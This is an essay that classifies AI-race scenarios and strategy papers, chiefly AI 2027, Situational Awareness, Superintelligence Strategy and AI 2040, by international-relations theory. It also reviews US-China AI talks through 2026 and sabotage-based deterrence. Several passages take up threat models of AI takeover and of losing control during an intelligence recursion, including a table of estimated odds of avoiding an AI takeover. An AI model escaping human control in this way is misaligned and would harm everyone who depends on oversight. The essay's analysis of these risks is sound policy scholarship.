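The main label for AI 2027 is offensive realist, because the United States, which leads the AI race, refuses to bargain, and this drives the plot in both endings. The secondary label is defensive realist, because China arms, steals and threatens war but repeatedly offers to stop if the United States will stop too. A strict offensive realist would expect China to seek dominance as soon as it had the chance, but China never gets that chance in the scenario. AI 2027 doesn't address whether China would still want a treaty if it were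 two months ahead, so the correct code for that question is "unclear".

### What does not fit realism

Much of the story takes place inside the two countries, and structural realism explains little of that part. China's AI programme is delayed because the general secretary favours manufacturing, although a strict structural realist would expect any leader in that position to respond to the same pressures. OpenBrain also has great influence over the US government. When officials consider nationalising the company in early 2027, tech industry leaders tell the president that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he drops the idea. Rival American companies later push for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has enough support from the president to prevent it.

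Public anger matters even more. After the leak, 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment lead it to vote for caution. In a summary of the story, the AI Futures Project notes that the company leaders and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down, which gives them a personal reason to oppose it. One changed vote out of ten would have produced a tie, and the international balance of power doesn't explain how any of the ten voted, so the right label for this decision is "none of the three".

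These domestic forces determine how carefully the United States builds its AI, but they hardly affect how it treats China. In the race ending, the public wants negotiations and does not get them. In the slowdown ending, the cautious side wins the vote, but the president still tries to defeat China a few months later.

### US–China relations on AI up to December 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues depict no talks on AI between the two governments before August 2027. But the two governments had held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, almost a year before the scenario came out. AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described the trip as the first visit by an American president in nine years. According to IENE's *Trump Brought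 Top Ceos to Beijing but Few Big Deals Emerge*, neither side mentioned AI in its account of the first day. But the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

Observers disagreed about how much the visit achieved. The Fudan commentary said it made the handling of AI issues more pragmatic. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American research institute, saw no structural change in the relationship. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on US–China technology ties, called the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain.

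Xi made a return visit to Washington in September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said that a third meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue does not commit either government to slowing AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly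 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Institutionalists can take some encouragement from this, since the channel gives each government information it would otherwise lack. But a realist could easily explain it too, because the leading country gives up very little by warning a rival about an accident. The scenario's central claim is that the leader will refuse limits on its own progress, and what the two governments agreed in September does not test that claim. Trump's and Bessent's remarks about keeping the lead are consistent with it.

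Shortly before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, as Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on the same scale, according to The Next Web. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, copies some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining the model itself, so it is much milder than the theft in AI 2027. Still, the accusations fit the scenario's expectation that the country behind will try to catch up by taking what it can from the leader.

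Chip policy fits the scenario less well. The United States still restricts exports of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but the Atlantic Council noted reports in May that Washington had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. A government that cared above all about relative gains would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. AI 2027 did allow for some legal sales, projecting that they would supply about a sixth of the computing power China added in the year to mid-2026. However, the Atlantic Council reported that the H200 sales might not go through because Beijing wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips, even less capable ones. AI 2027 did not anticipate this choice, which looks like realist self-help. In the scenario, China takes every chip it can buy or smuggle.

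In July 2026, AI company staff called for an international effort to pace AI development. In AI 2027, the worried employees ask only that their own company pause, and its leaders tell the president to keep racing.

### Which claims can already be tested?

| Claim about states | When it is due | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to merge its AI companies' research | From mid-2026, complete about a year later | American agencies still named six separate companies in September |
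| China takes AI technology from American companies | Throughout | American officials allege it, mainly through distillation |
| The United States restricts chip sales to China | Throughout, tighter from August 2027 | Controls remain, with reported exceptions |
| Governments seriously consider AI arms control | August 2027 | Talks on AI risks in 2024 and 2026, but no agreed limits on development |
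| China steals a leading model and the United States retaliates | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| The United States refuses a treaty and plans strikes | August to November 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI systems negotiate a settlement | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |

The claims that can already be checked provide little evidence about which theory of states is right, because realists and institutionalists would both expect rivals to spy on each other, restrict some exports and talk. China's share of computing power can also be checked, but only roughly, because any estimate would have to include smuggled chips. The claims that best distinguish the theories, especially the refusal of a treaty, are all set in 2027 or later.

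Those dates may slip without counting against AI 2027's assumptions about states. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI when it published the scenario, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. In the story, the White House turns down a treaty when AI is already doing most of the research at the leading company and a few months' lead looks decisive. If AI reaches that point in 2029, the prediction that Washington would refuse a treaty should be tested then. A binding limit on training that Washington accepted while it was still ahead would be strong evidence against the prediction, but another hotline would not be.

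## What do Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy assume about power?

AI 2027 gives almost no argument for the leading country's refusal to sign a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made one in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series from June 2024. Axios described him at the time as a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and the founder of a firm that invests in AGI. He argues that the United States must reach superintelligence well ahead of China and then offer other countries terms.

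Nine months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that rivals would sabotage any country that tried this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

Both documents mix forecasts with recommendations. The labels below, like those for AI 2027, come from a single coder.

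### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has five steps. Aschenbrenner presents steps 1, 2 and 4 as forecasts and steps 3 and 5 as recommendations.

1. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete for it.
3. The United States and its democratic allies must stay well ahead.
4. The US government will take charge of the American effort by 2027 or 2028.
5. Once an American victory is certain, the United States should offer China and other countries a deal.

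In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner supports the claim about military advantage with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He adds that nuclear weapons might not save the country that is behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles. These are beliefs about technology, so the code is "none of the three". But they imply that coming second is fatal for governments, as advocates of the hydrogen bomb also believed.

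Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by building more and stealing more. It can already make chips that deliver a half to a third of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, and in a decade it has added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Poor security at American companies would let its spies steal what else it needs. He expects an all-out Chinese effort once the Communist Party understands what falling behind would mean for national power, and he expects Washington to act for much the same reason. This premise is realist because it explains each country's behavior by its position. It is unclear whether the realism is offensive or defensive, since a China that wanted only to survive would do the same.

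One of Aschenbrenner's two reasons why the United States must lead is that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, with robot police that never disobey. He admits that he does not know the Communist Party's intentions, but he thinks its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, makes the risk too great. Mearsheimer also reasons from uncertainty about intentions, but he applies it to every state. Aschenbrenner relies on the American constitution to restrain an American winner, although he thinks anyone would find it hard to resist using such power. An argument that depends on a country's form of government is liberal in the broad sense the TRIP coders used, but the six-question scheme has no column for it.

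His other reason is safety. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. Developers with a two-year lead could stop for six months during one to check that they still have control, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. This reason would apply whoever the rival was.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, since the first country to build some could threaten all the others. AI resembles that disarmed world if a few months' lead is decisive. He even counts Jervis's example, the Washington Naval Treaty, among the agreements that made matters worse.

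Aschenbrenner argues for this pessimism rather than assuming it as a geopolitical prior, but his argument depends on the undefended assumption that a country could run a crash programme in secret for long enough to win. The appendix to AI 2027 takes the opposite view, that a small hidden site could not compete with large monitored ones. The passage is also weaker evidence of realism than it first appears, because an institutionalist would expect a treaty to fail too if nobody could detect cheating.

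Aschenbrenner describes the government project in another chapter, *The Project*. He predicts that the leading American companies will more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, that Congress will provide trillions of dollars and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He compares this to March 2020, when the country went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. He expects the project to happen whichever party holds the White House, which is how a structural realist would reason. In AI 2027, by contrast, tech leaders talk the president out of nationalising OpenBrain.

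The deal comes last and has two tiers. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help to develop superintelligence, as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries, including dictatorships, would receive its peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. The United States would make China this offer once China knew it could not win. American military power would back the arrangement, as Aschenbrenner says it backs the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

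### Offensive realism, hegemonic order or liberal alliance?

Aschenbrenner's plan in Situational Awareness contains ideas from three schools of international relations. Offensive realists explain why a state would seek hegemony. Theorists of hegemonic order focus more on what a dominant state does after it has won, which is to set rules, offer protection and share enough of the benefits that weaker states go along. Liberals argue that democracies can trust each other in ways they cannot trust dictatorships.

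If China were a democracy, Aschenbrenner's argument that close races are dangerous would still hold, as would his argument against treaties, but his case for an American victory in particular would be much weaker. Mearsheimer's reasoning would not change. An offensive realist would also be reluctant to share the most powerful weapon ever made with allies, who may worry about relative gains too. Aschenbrenner wants to share it, partly so that allies can check how the United States uses it.

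Even so, the two most heavily weighted questions in the scheme have realist answers. China accepts the deal because it has lost, force holds the deal together, and no government changes its aims. The main label is offensive realist and the secondary label is liberal. "Hegemonic order" is a good name for the world Aschenbrenner hopes for, but it does not explain why states would race to get there.

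### "AGI realism" and its critics

Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism" in his final chapter, *Parting Thoughts*. Its three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that "America must lead" and that "we need to not screw it up". He contrasts it with two camps as he sees them: "doomers", who ignore the threat from dictatorships and want to pause AI, and "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who deny the risks and want faster progress.

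The "realism" here is about AI and need not involve realism in international relations. An institutionalist could agree that superintelligence is a matter of national security and conclude that both countries need inspectors. A defensive realist could reject American leadership as a goal because it would frighten other states into arming. Aschenbrenner's warning that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first" also fits poorly with structural realism, since it makes the outcome depend on who rules the winning country.

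*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a constructivist objection to Aschenbrenner's claim to be describing what will happen. It calls his account "performative", meaning that people who come to believe it will help make it true. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove the great threats of the twentieth century because appeals to defend the nation won out over appeals to protect humanity. Such appeals are part of what scholars call securitisation, in which people turn an issue into a security threat by persuading others to treat it as one.

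Aschenbrenner's text contains a reply, because he expects governments to notice AI's military value whatever essayists write, just as they eventually noticed the atomic bomb's. The physicist Leo Szilard's early warnings had little effect until experiments convinced other scientists. Yet Aschenbrenner also writes that the world's fate currently rests on a few hundred people who understand what is coming. If so, their beliefs about China matter, and his essays could well change them.

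His nuclear precedent is also weaker than he suggests. The United States did offer terms from a position of strength in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, by proposing the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty is at least as good a precedent for a deal between balanced rivals as for one that a winner dictates. Aschenbrenner could answer that the American lead in 1946 was too small to be decisive and that superintelligence would provide a much larger one.

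Even a much larger lead may not make other countries obey. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021, and it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, when it had no serious rival. It used far less than its full strength in both cases. But Aschenbrenner's plan has the same difficulty, because other governments would have to believe that the United States would use force against any country that started its own project.

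### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues make a more conventional realist objection, that a bid for hegemony provokes resistance. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily find the project's data centres and that China would not wait for the result. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also argues against a race to superintelligence, using game theory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

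*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from a near-textbook statement of defensive realism: states compete from a need to protect themselves, "not from a desire for dominance." Hendrycks and colleagues assert this without arguing for it, so it is a geopolitical prior.

Superintelligence Strategy calls its theory of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Suppose the United States tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. China would be in danger, along with everyone else, if the United States lost control of the AI, and could be dominated if the United States kept control. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. American leaders can foresee this, so they do not try, and the same reasoning restrains China.

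Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. In their example, developers make 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think an all-out recursion would probably end with people losing control.

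A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, the government could openly hack cooling systems and power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, but they also want governments to maintain it. Governments would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. They would also build the centres far from cities, tell each other what would provoke an attack, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. The stalemate would be temporary.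 Governments that had grown rich from AI would have more to gain from peace, and might then run a slow recursion under joint supervision and share the benefits.

Superintelligence Strategy relies on the threat of force to restrain states, and says they will break their treaties without it. Its main label is therefore defensive realist. Its secondary label is institutionalist because the plan also includes inspections and joint supervision. The hoped-for détente does not count as constructivist, because only the governments' incentives change.

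| Question | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | States, with the democracies as a bloc | States, though terrorists and uncontrolled AI also threaten them |
| What do they want? | China wants power; the United States wants a lead that protects it and other democracies | Security, though a monopoly on superintelligence tempts them |
| Do they count relative gains? | Yes; months may decide the outcome | Yes; a large gap threatens survival |
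| Do they reach agreements? | With China, only once it has lost | Yes, between rivals who can stop each other |
| What makes agreements hold? | American power, plus shared benefits | The threat of sabotage, plus inspection |
| Can their interests change? | No | No, but their incentives can |

### Why one fear leads to two strategies

*Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both treat a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to a country's survival. A note in *Situational Awareness* predicts "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before they give it an unbeatable advantage. *Situational Awareness* calls for the government to defend against such attacks, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of them to keep the peace.

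The disagreement is largely about whether a country can protect its AI project. Aschenbrenner wants strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and guarded data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any of this would stop a superpower. They argue that purging Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, would drive talent abroad. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and a rival could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues are also more worried about losing control of the AI, a risk that Aschenbrenner considers manageable.

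Invented numbers can illustrate how much these beliefs matter. A bid for dominance succeeds only if rivals fail to stop it and its developers keep control of the AI. If the two risks are independent and each is 10 per cent, the bid succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If instead the chance of being stopped is 80 per cent and the chance of losing control is 50 per cent, the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A government that wanted only to be safe might make the bid in the first case, but would be foolish to do so in the second.

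The two papers also disagree about what happens if the United States holds back. Situational Awareness warns that slowing down may hand victory to China. Superintelligence Strategy argues that neither country can win, because each can sabotage the other's project. The Chinese government's threats are therefore useful in its account, because they restrain American recklessness. That role is hard to reconcile with Situational Awareness, which treats that government as the main danger.

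### Would mutual sabotage work?

Critics have questioned almost every part of MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early response, and Michael Mazarr of RAND restated its case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a rival could deter the sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

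Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI projects are easy to damage because their data centres are huge and hot, their security is lax and their chips come through a fragile supply chain. A saboteur would not need to destroy everything, and might never be identified. This is a reasonable answer to the doubt about capability, but it does less to settle the doubt about escalation, because an attack severe enough to stop a national project would be hard to pass off as an accident.

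It would also be hard to know when to strike. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, so a country could keep advancing without ever giving its rival a clear reason to attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would also struggle to observe each other's progress. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and misread what it saw.

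Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold, and that it would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. The researcher David Abecassis thinks it could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have never said which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid. The comparison is imperfect because automated research happens out of sight inside a data centre, whereas everyone notices a blackout. Deterring an intelligence recursion would therefore depend on the inspections far more than deterring attacks on a power grid does.

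Mazarr's most theoretical objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and say it needs to last only some years, until governments can move to a more stable arrangement with better verification.

In Jervis's terms, MAIM is an odd kind of defensive realism, because it relies on attack being easier than defence. That could still be stabilizing if sabotage could destroy a rival's bid for dominance but not the rival itself. But a country that wanted to dominate could use the same weapons to cripple its opponent's project while continuing its own. A defensive realist government and an offensive realist one would build the same sabotage units, so rivals would have trouble telling which kind of government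 they faced.

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that sabotage would deter a determined government, since it would lose about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats can still help if the government goes ahead. It would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might choose less risky research methods. If it ignored every warning, other countries would at least know its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the original one, which was that a stalemate would postpone superintelligence.

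MAIM and *Situational Awareness* both assume that one country could pull far enough ahead to dominate. Mazarr questions this premise too, as do Wildeford and Delaney, who note that China was only about six months behind in 2025 and could steal what it lacked. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, becoming strong in some fields long before others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

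### What the authors have said since

Aschenbrenner has also made the argument in interviews, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the stakes include "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives" (quoted in Dubach 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). Dubach, who assessed Aschenbrenner's record in May 2026, sees his forecasts as converging on a single decisive event. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project is not due until 2027 or 2028.

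Hendrycks has moved further towards institutionalism. In the 2025 reply, he and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that governments have little reason to rush into inspections, but that a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to show that its project is harmless. Threats could later back up the inspectors under a negotiated agreement. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that a country that threatens to stop it is protecting the balance of power.

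RAND researchers have since offered alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make sure it can survive whatever happens during the race, rather than try to win it or slow it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also recommends that the United States disperse, hide and harden its data centres so that no rival could expect a first strike to succeed.

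Mazarr reasons as a defensive realist, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but gives the opposite advice on data centres. Mazarr thinks a country with well-protected data centres has less to fear and less reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues think its rivals would see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

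## Why do the authors of AI 2027 have rivals cooperate in AI 2040?

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to leave their data centres open to attack, so that nobody dares to build superintelligence alone. The United States and China go further in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 with largely the same team as *AI 2027*. In a deal the team calls Plan A, the two countries agree to slow AI development, admit each other's inspectors and build their new data centres where the other side can easily destroy them. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

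AI 2040 has rivals cooperate because it is a recommendation, whereas AI 2027 is a forecast, in which the American president refuses a treaty while the United States is ahead. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that the American government in AI 2040 is wise because the writers decided it would be, but other governments must behave believably and will try to thwart America when that serves them. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some text to AI 2040, but he is not one of the latter's six listed authors, who include Thomas Larsen, the lead author, and Daniel Kokotajlo.

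A coder should therefore treat America's offer as evidence of what Larsen and colleagues want, and China's response as evidence of what they think is plausible. China behaves much as it does in AI 2027, where it also asks for limits because it is losing. Kokotajlo's view of leading powers has not changed much either. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that the United States was probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

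### How the deal works

Hamamoto (2026) summarizes the plot in *What Is AI 2040?*. AI dominates the 2028 American election. The next year the president declares that the race must end and proposes international cooperation, and Chinese leaders accept. They have been worrying about unrest, lost jobs, AI systems that nobody controls, and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

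Both countries start with crude but quick checks. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish what they have bought and sold, starting with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. Companies stop training new models but keep serving customers with existing ones, and each side fits the other's data centres with devices that can detect new training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing power. Most of the world has by then joined the deal, whose members call themselves the Consortium.

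Governments can control the supply of new chips because few companies can design advanced AI chips, few factories can make them, and a single Dutch company builds the machines that make the most advanced ones. In Alexander's account, the United States and China post inspectors at the factories and order them to sell only to licensed customers. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. He estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

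Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it in public. Data centres that train AI publish running logs of their work, including the methods, though companies keep the finished models to themselves and customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits because auditors could miss something, or a company could misbehave between visits. Rival companies would also read the logs, and would have the knowledge and motive to raise the alarm. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops further advances while researchers work on making AI trustworthy. Five years later it allows a careful move to superintelligence.

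A government could still cheat by using hidden chips. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo argues that if the time needed were much shorter, an open race would be even more dangerous. If a tiny secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in months because they have far more chips. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race, but it does not show that a deal would hold if secret projects could move that fast.

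Governments also need to know where their own chips are. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to account for some of the chips in China. The government might then want a deal but have no way to prove its good faith.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A slowdown creates a new danger because companies keep building data centres while it lasts. Kokotajlo thinks that if a country was a year from superintelligence in 2029 and the deal collapsed in 2033, the extra chips might let it finish in about a month. The team therefore wants governments to be able to destroy any computing power, or compute, that companies have added since the deal. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

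Kokotajlo describes two methods and recommends using both. New chips could need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, within reach of its rival's forces, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before handing them over. The economic damage would be huge, but neither country would have to fire missiles at the other's home territory.

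The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for deterrence by sabotage. This version addresses Mazarr's objection that the targets would be too hard to hit, because under Plan A the two governments agree to keep new targets within reach. It is less clear that either government would carry out the threat.

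A government that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. The researcher Tom Davidson pointed out that, as economies come to depend on AI, China might break the deal and bet that the United States would not wreck its own economy in response. Kokotajlo replied that he wants retaliation to be very damaging, so that governments use the threat to prevent superintelligence rather than to win tariff disputes. But he conceded that the threat could fail. For example, under a new president who strongly favoured AI, some American companies might say they saw a safe path to superintelligence and start down it. Other governments might think it would probably turn out fine and be too afraid of the economic damage to stop them.

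An example with invented numbers shows how the threat might weaken over time. Suppose a government thinks a disaster caused by its rival's AI project would be ten times as bad for it as losing its own new chips. It should act if it puts the chance of disaster above 10 per cent. If the chips later become twice as valuable to its economy and the disaster would be just as bad as before, it should act only above 20 per cent. The rival also has more to lose by then, so economic growth makes punishment less likely but more harmful. It is hard to say which effect would matter more.

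### What the authors expect instead

AI 2040 describes several plans, and its authors do not expect governments to choose Plan A. Five of the six authors gave estimates, which Hamamoto takes from a supplement to the scenario. The last column shows what one of them, Eli Lifland, thinks would happen if governments tried each plan from early 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | Authors' odds that it happens | Lifland's chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
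|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the time gained on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies without sabotaging China | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | Lets its leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

Lifland has little confidence in his exact figures, but all five authors consider Plan D the most likely path and still agree with AI 2027 on this point. For Plan A or something like it, 80,000 Hours gives a higher range of 5 to 20 per cent. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, so the two ranges may come from different dates as well as different definitions.

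Plan B is a campaign to slow China by force. The president announces an American-led coalition whose members will share the best AI, and says countries outside it will become adversaries. The government merges the main American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project under the president's ultimate control. Aschenbrenner would make China a similar offer, but only at the end of the race.

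Other governments ask how they can check that the United States is keeping its word, but it refuses to admit their inspectors. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, each fearing that the other will do so first. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war. Larsen and colleagues think that Plan B, done well, might gain more time than Plan C. But they consider the risk of war high and warn that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

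Talks fail in Plan C, as in Plan B, because China insists on verifying American compliance and the United States will not let it. Inspection therefore distinguishes the deal in Plan A from the failed talks in Plans B and C.

Even if governments adopted Plan A, they might not keep it. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the team's own analysis gives the deal a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the remaining 52 per cent by the authors' 3 to 15 per cent chance of adoption gives only about a 2 to 8 per cent chance that governments adopt the deal and keep it in good order for a decade.

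This pessimism about agreements helps explain why the team allows any AI progress. Its members sympathize with Plan S, under which governments stop developing more advanced AI indefinitely, and think it might be better than Plan A. But they think such a halt could well collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race. Alexander points to arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

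### Answers to the six questions

One coder assigned the labels for Plan A, as for the earlier documents.

| Question | Answer in Plan A | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Mainly two governments, with other countries joining later | Realist |
| What do they want? | China wants to avoid domination; the United States wants to keep control of AI and avoid war | Defensive realist for China; unclear for the United States, whose choice the writers stipulate |
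| Do they count relative gains? | Yes; they fix shares of computing power and limit growth | Realist |
| Do they reach agreements? | Yes, because both gain and each can check on the other | Institutionalist |
| What makes agreements hold? | The threat of destroying compute, with inspections and public logs | Defensive realist, with a large institutionalist element |
| Can their interests change? | No, but governments learn more about the danger | Institutionalist |

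The terms of the deal show how much the two governments care about relative gains. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms, since the research is published, but keeps a lead in chips. According to Hamamoto, it receives 35 per cent of computing power and robots, China 20 per cent and the rest of the world 45 per cent. Most of that last share goes to countries that could cause trouble, namely nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories.

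Governments also limit economic growth, to keep one country from far outgrowing its rival. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, so that the first multiplies by 2.5 each year and the second by 2. After ten years, the American economy's size relative to China's would have increased by a factor of (2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9, enough for America to crush China.

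Plan A's main label is defensive realist and its secondary label is institutionalist, the same pair as for *Superintelligence Strategy*. Defensive realist comes first because the team does not trust inspection and shared benefits to keep the deal safe without the power to destroy compute. Kokotajlo said in the interview that he and his colleagues were "trying to be realist" about how governments would bargain. A second coder could reasonably reverse the two labels, because whether the governments make a deal at all depends on inspection.

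The plan draws little on constructivism. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who had recently been hostile planned together every day. But the Soviet Union was then spying on the American atomic bomb project, and he does not suggest that the two governments came to see each other as friends.

### A deal without rules for disputes

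The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A is only half a deal. Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor and could destroy each other's chips, but says almost nothing about how governments would decide what to allow.

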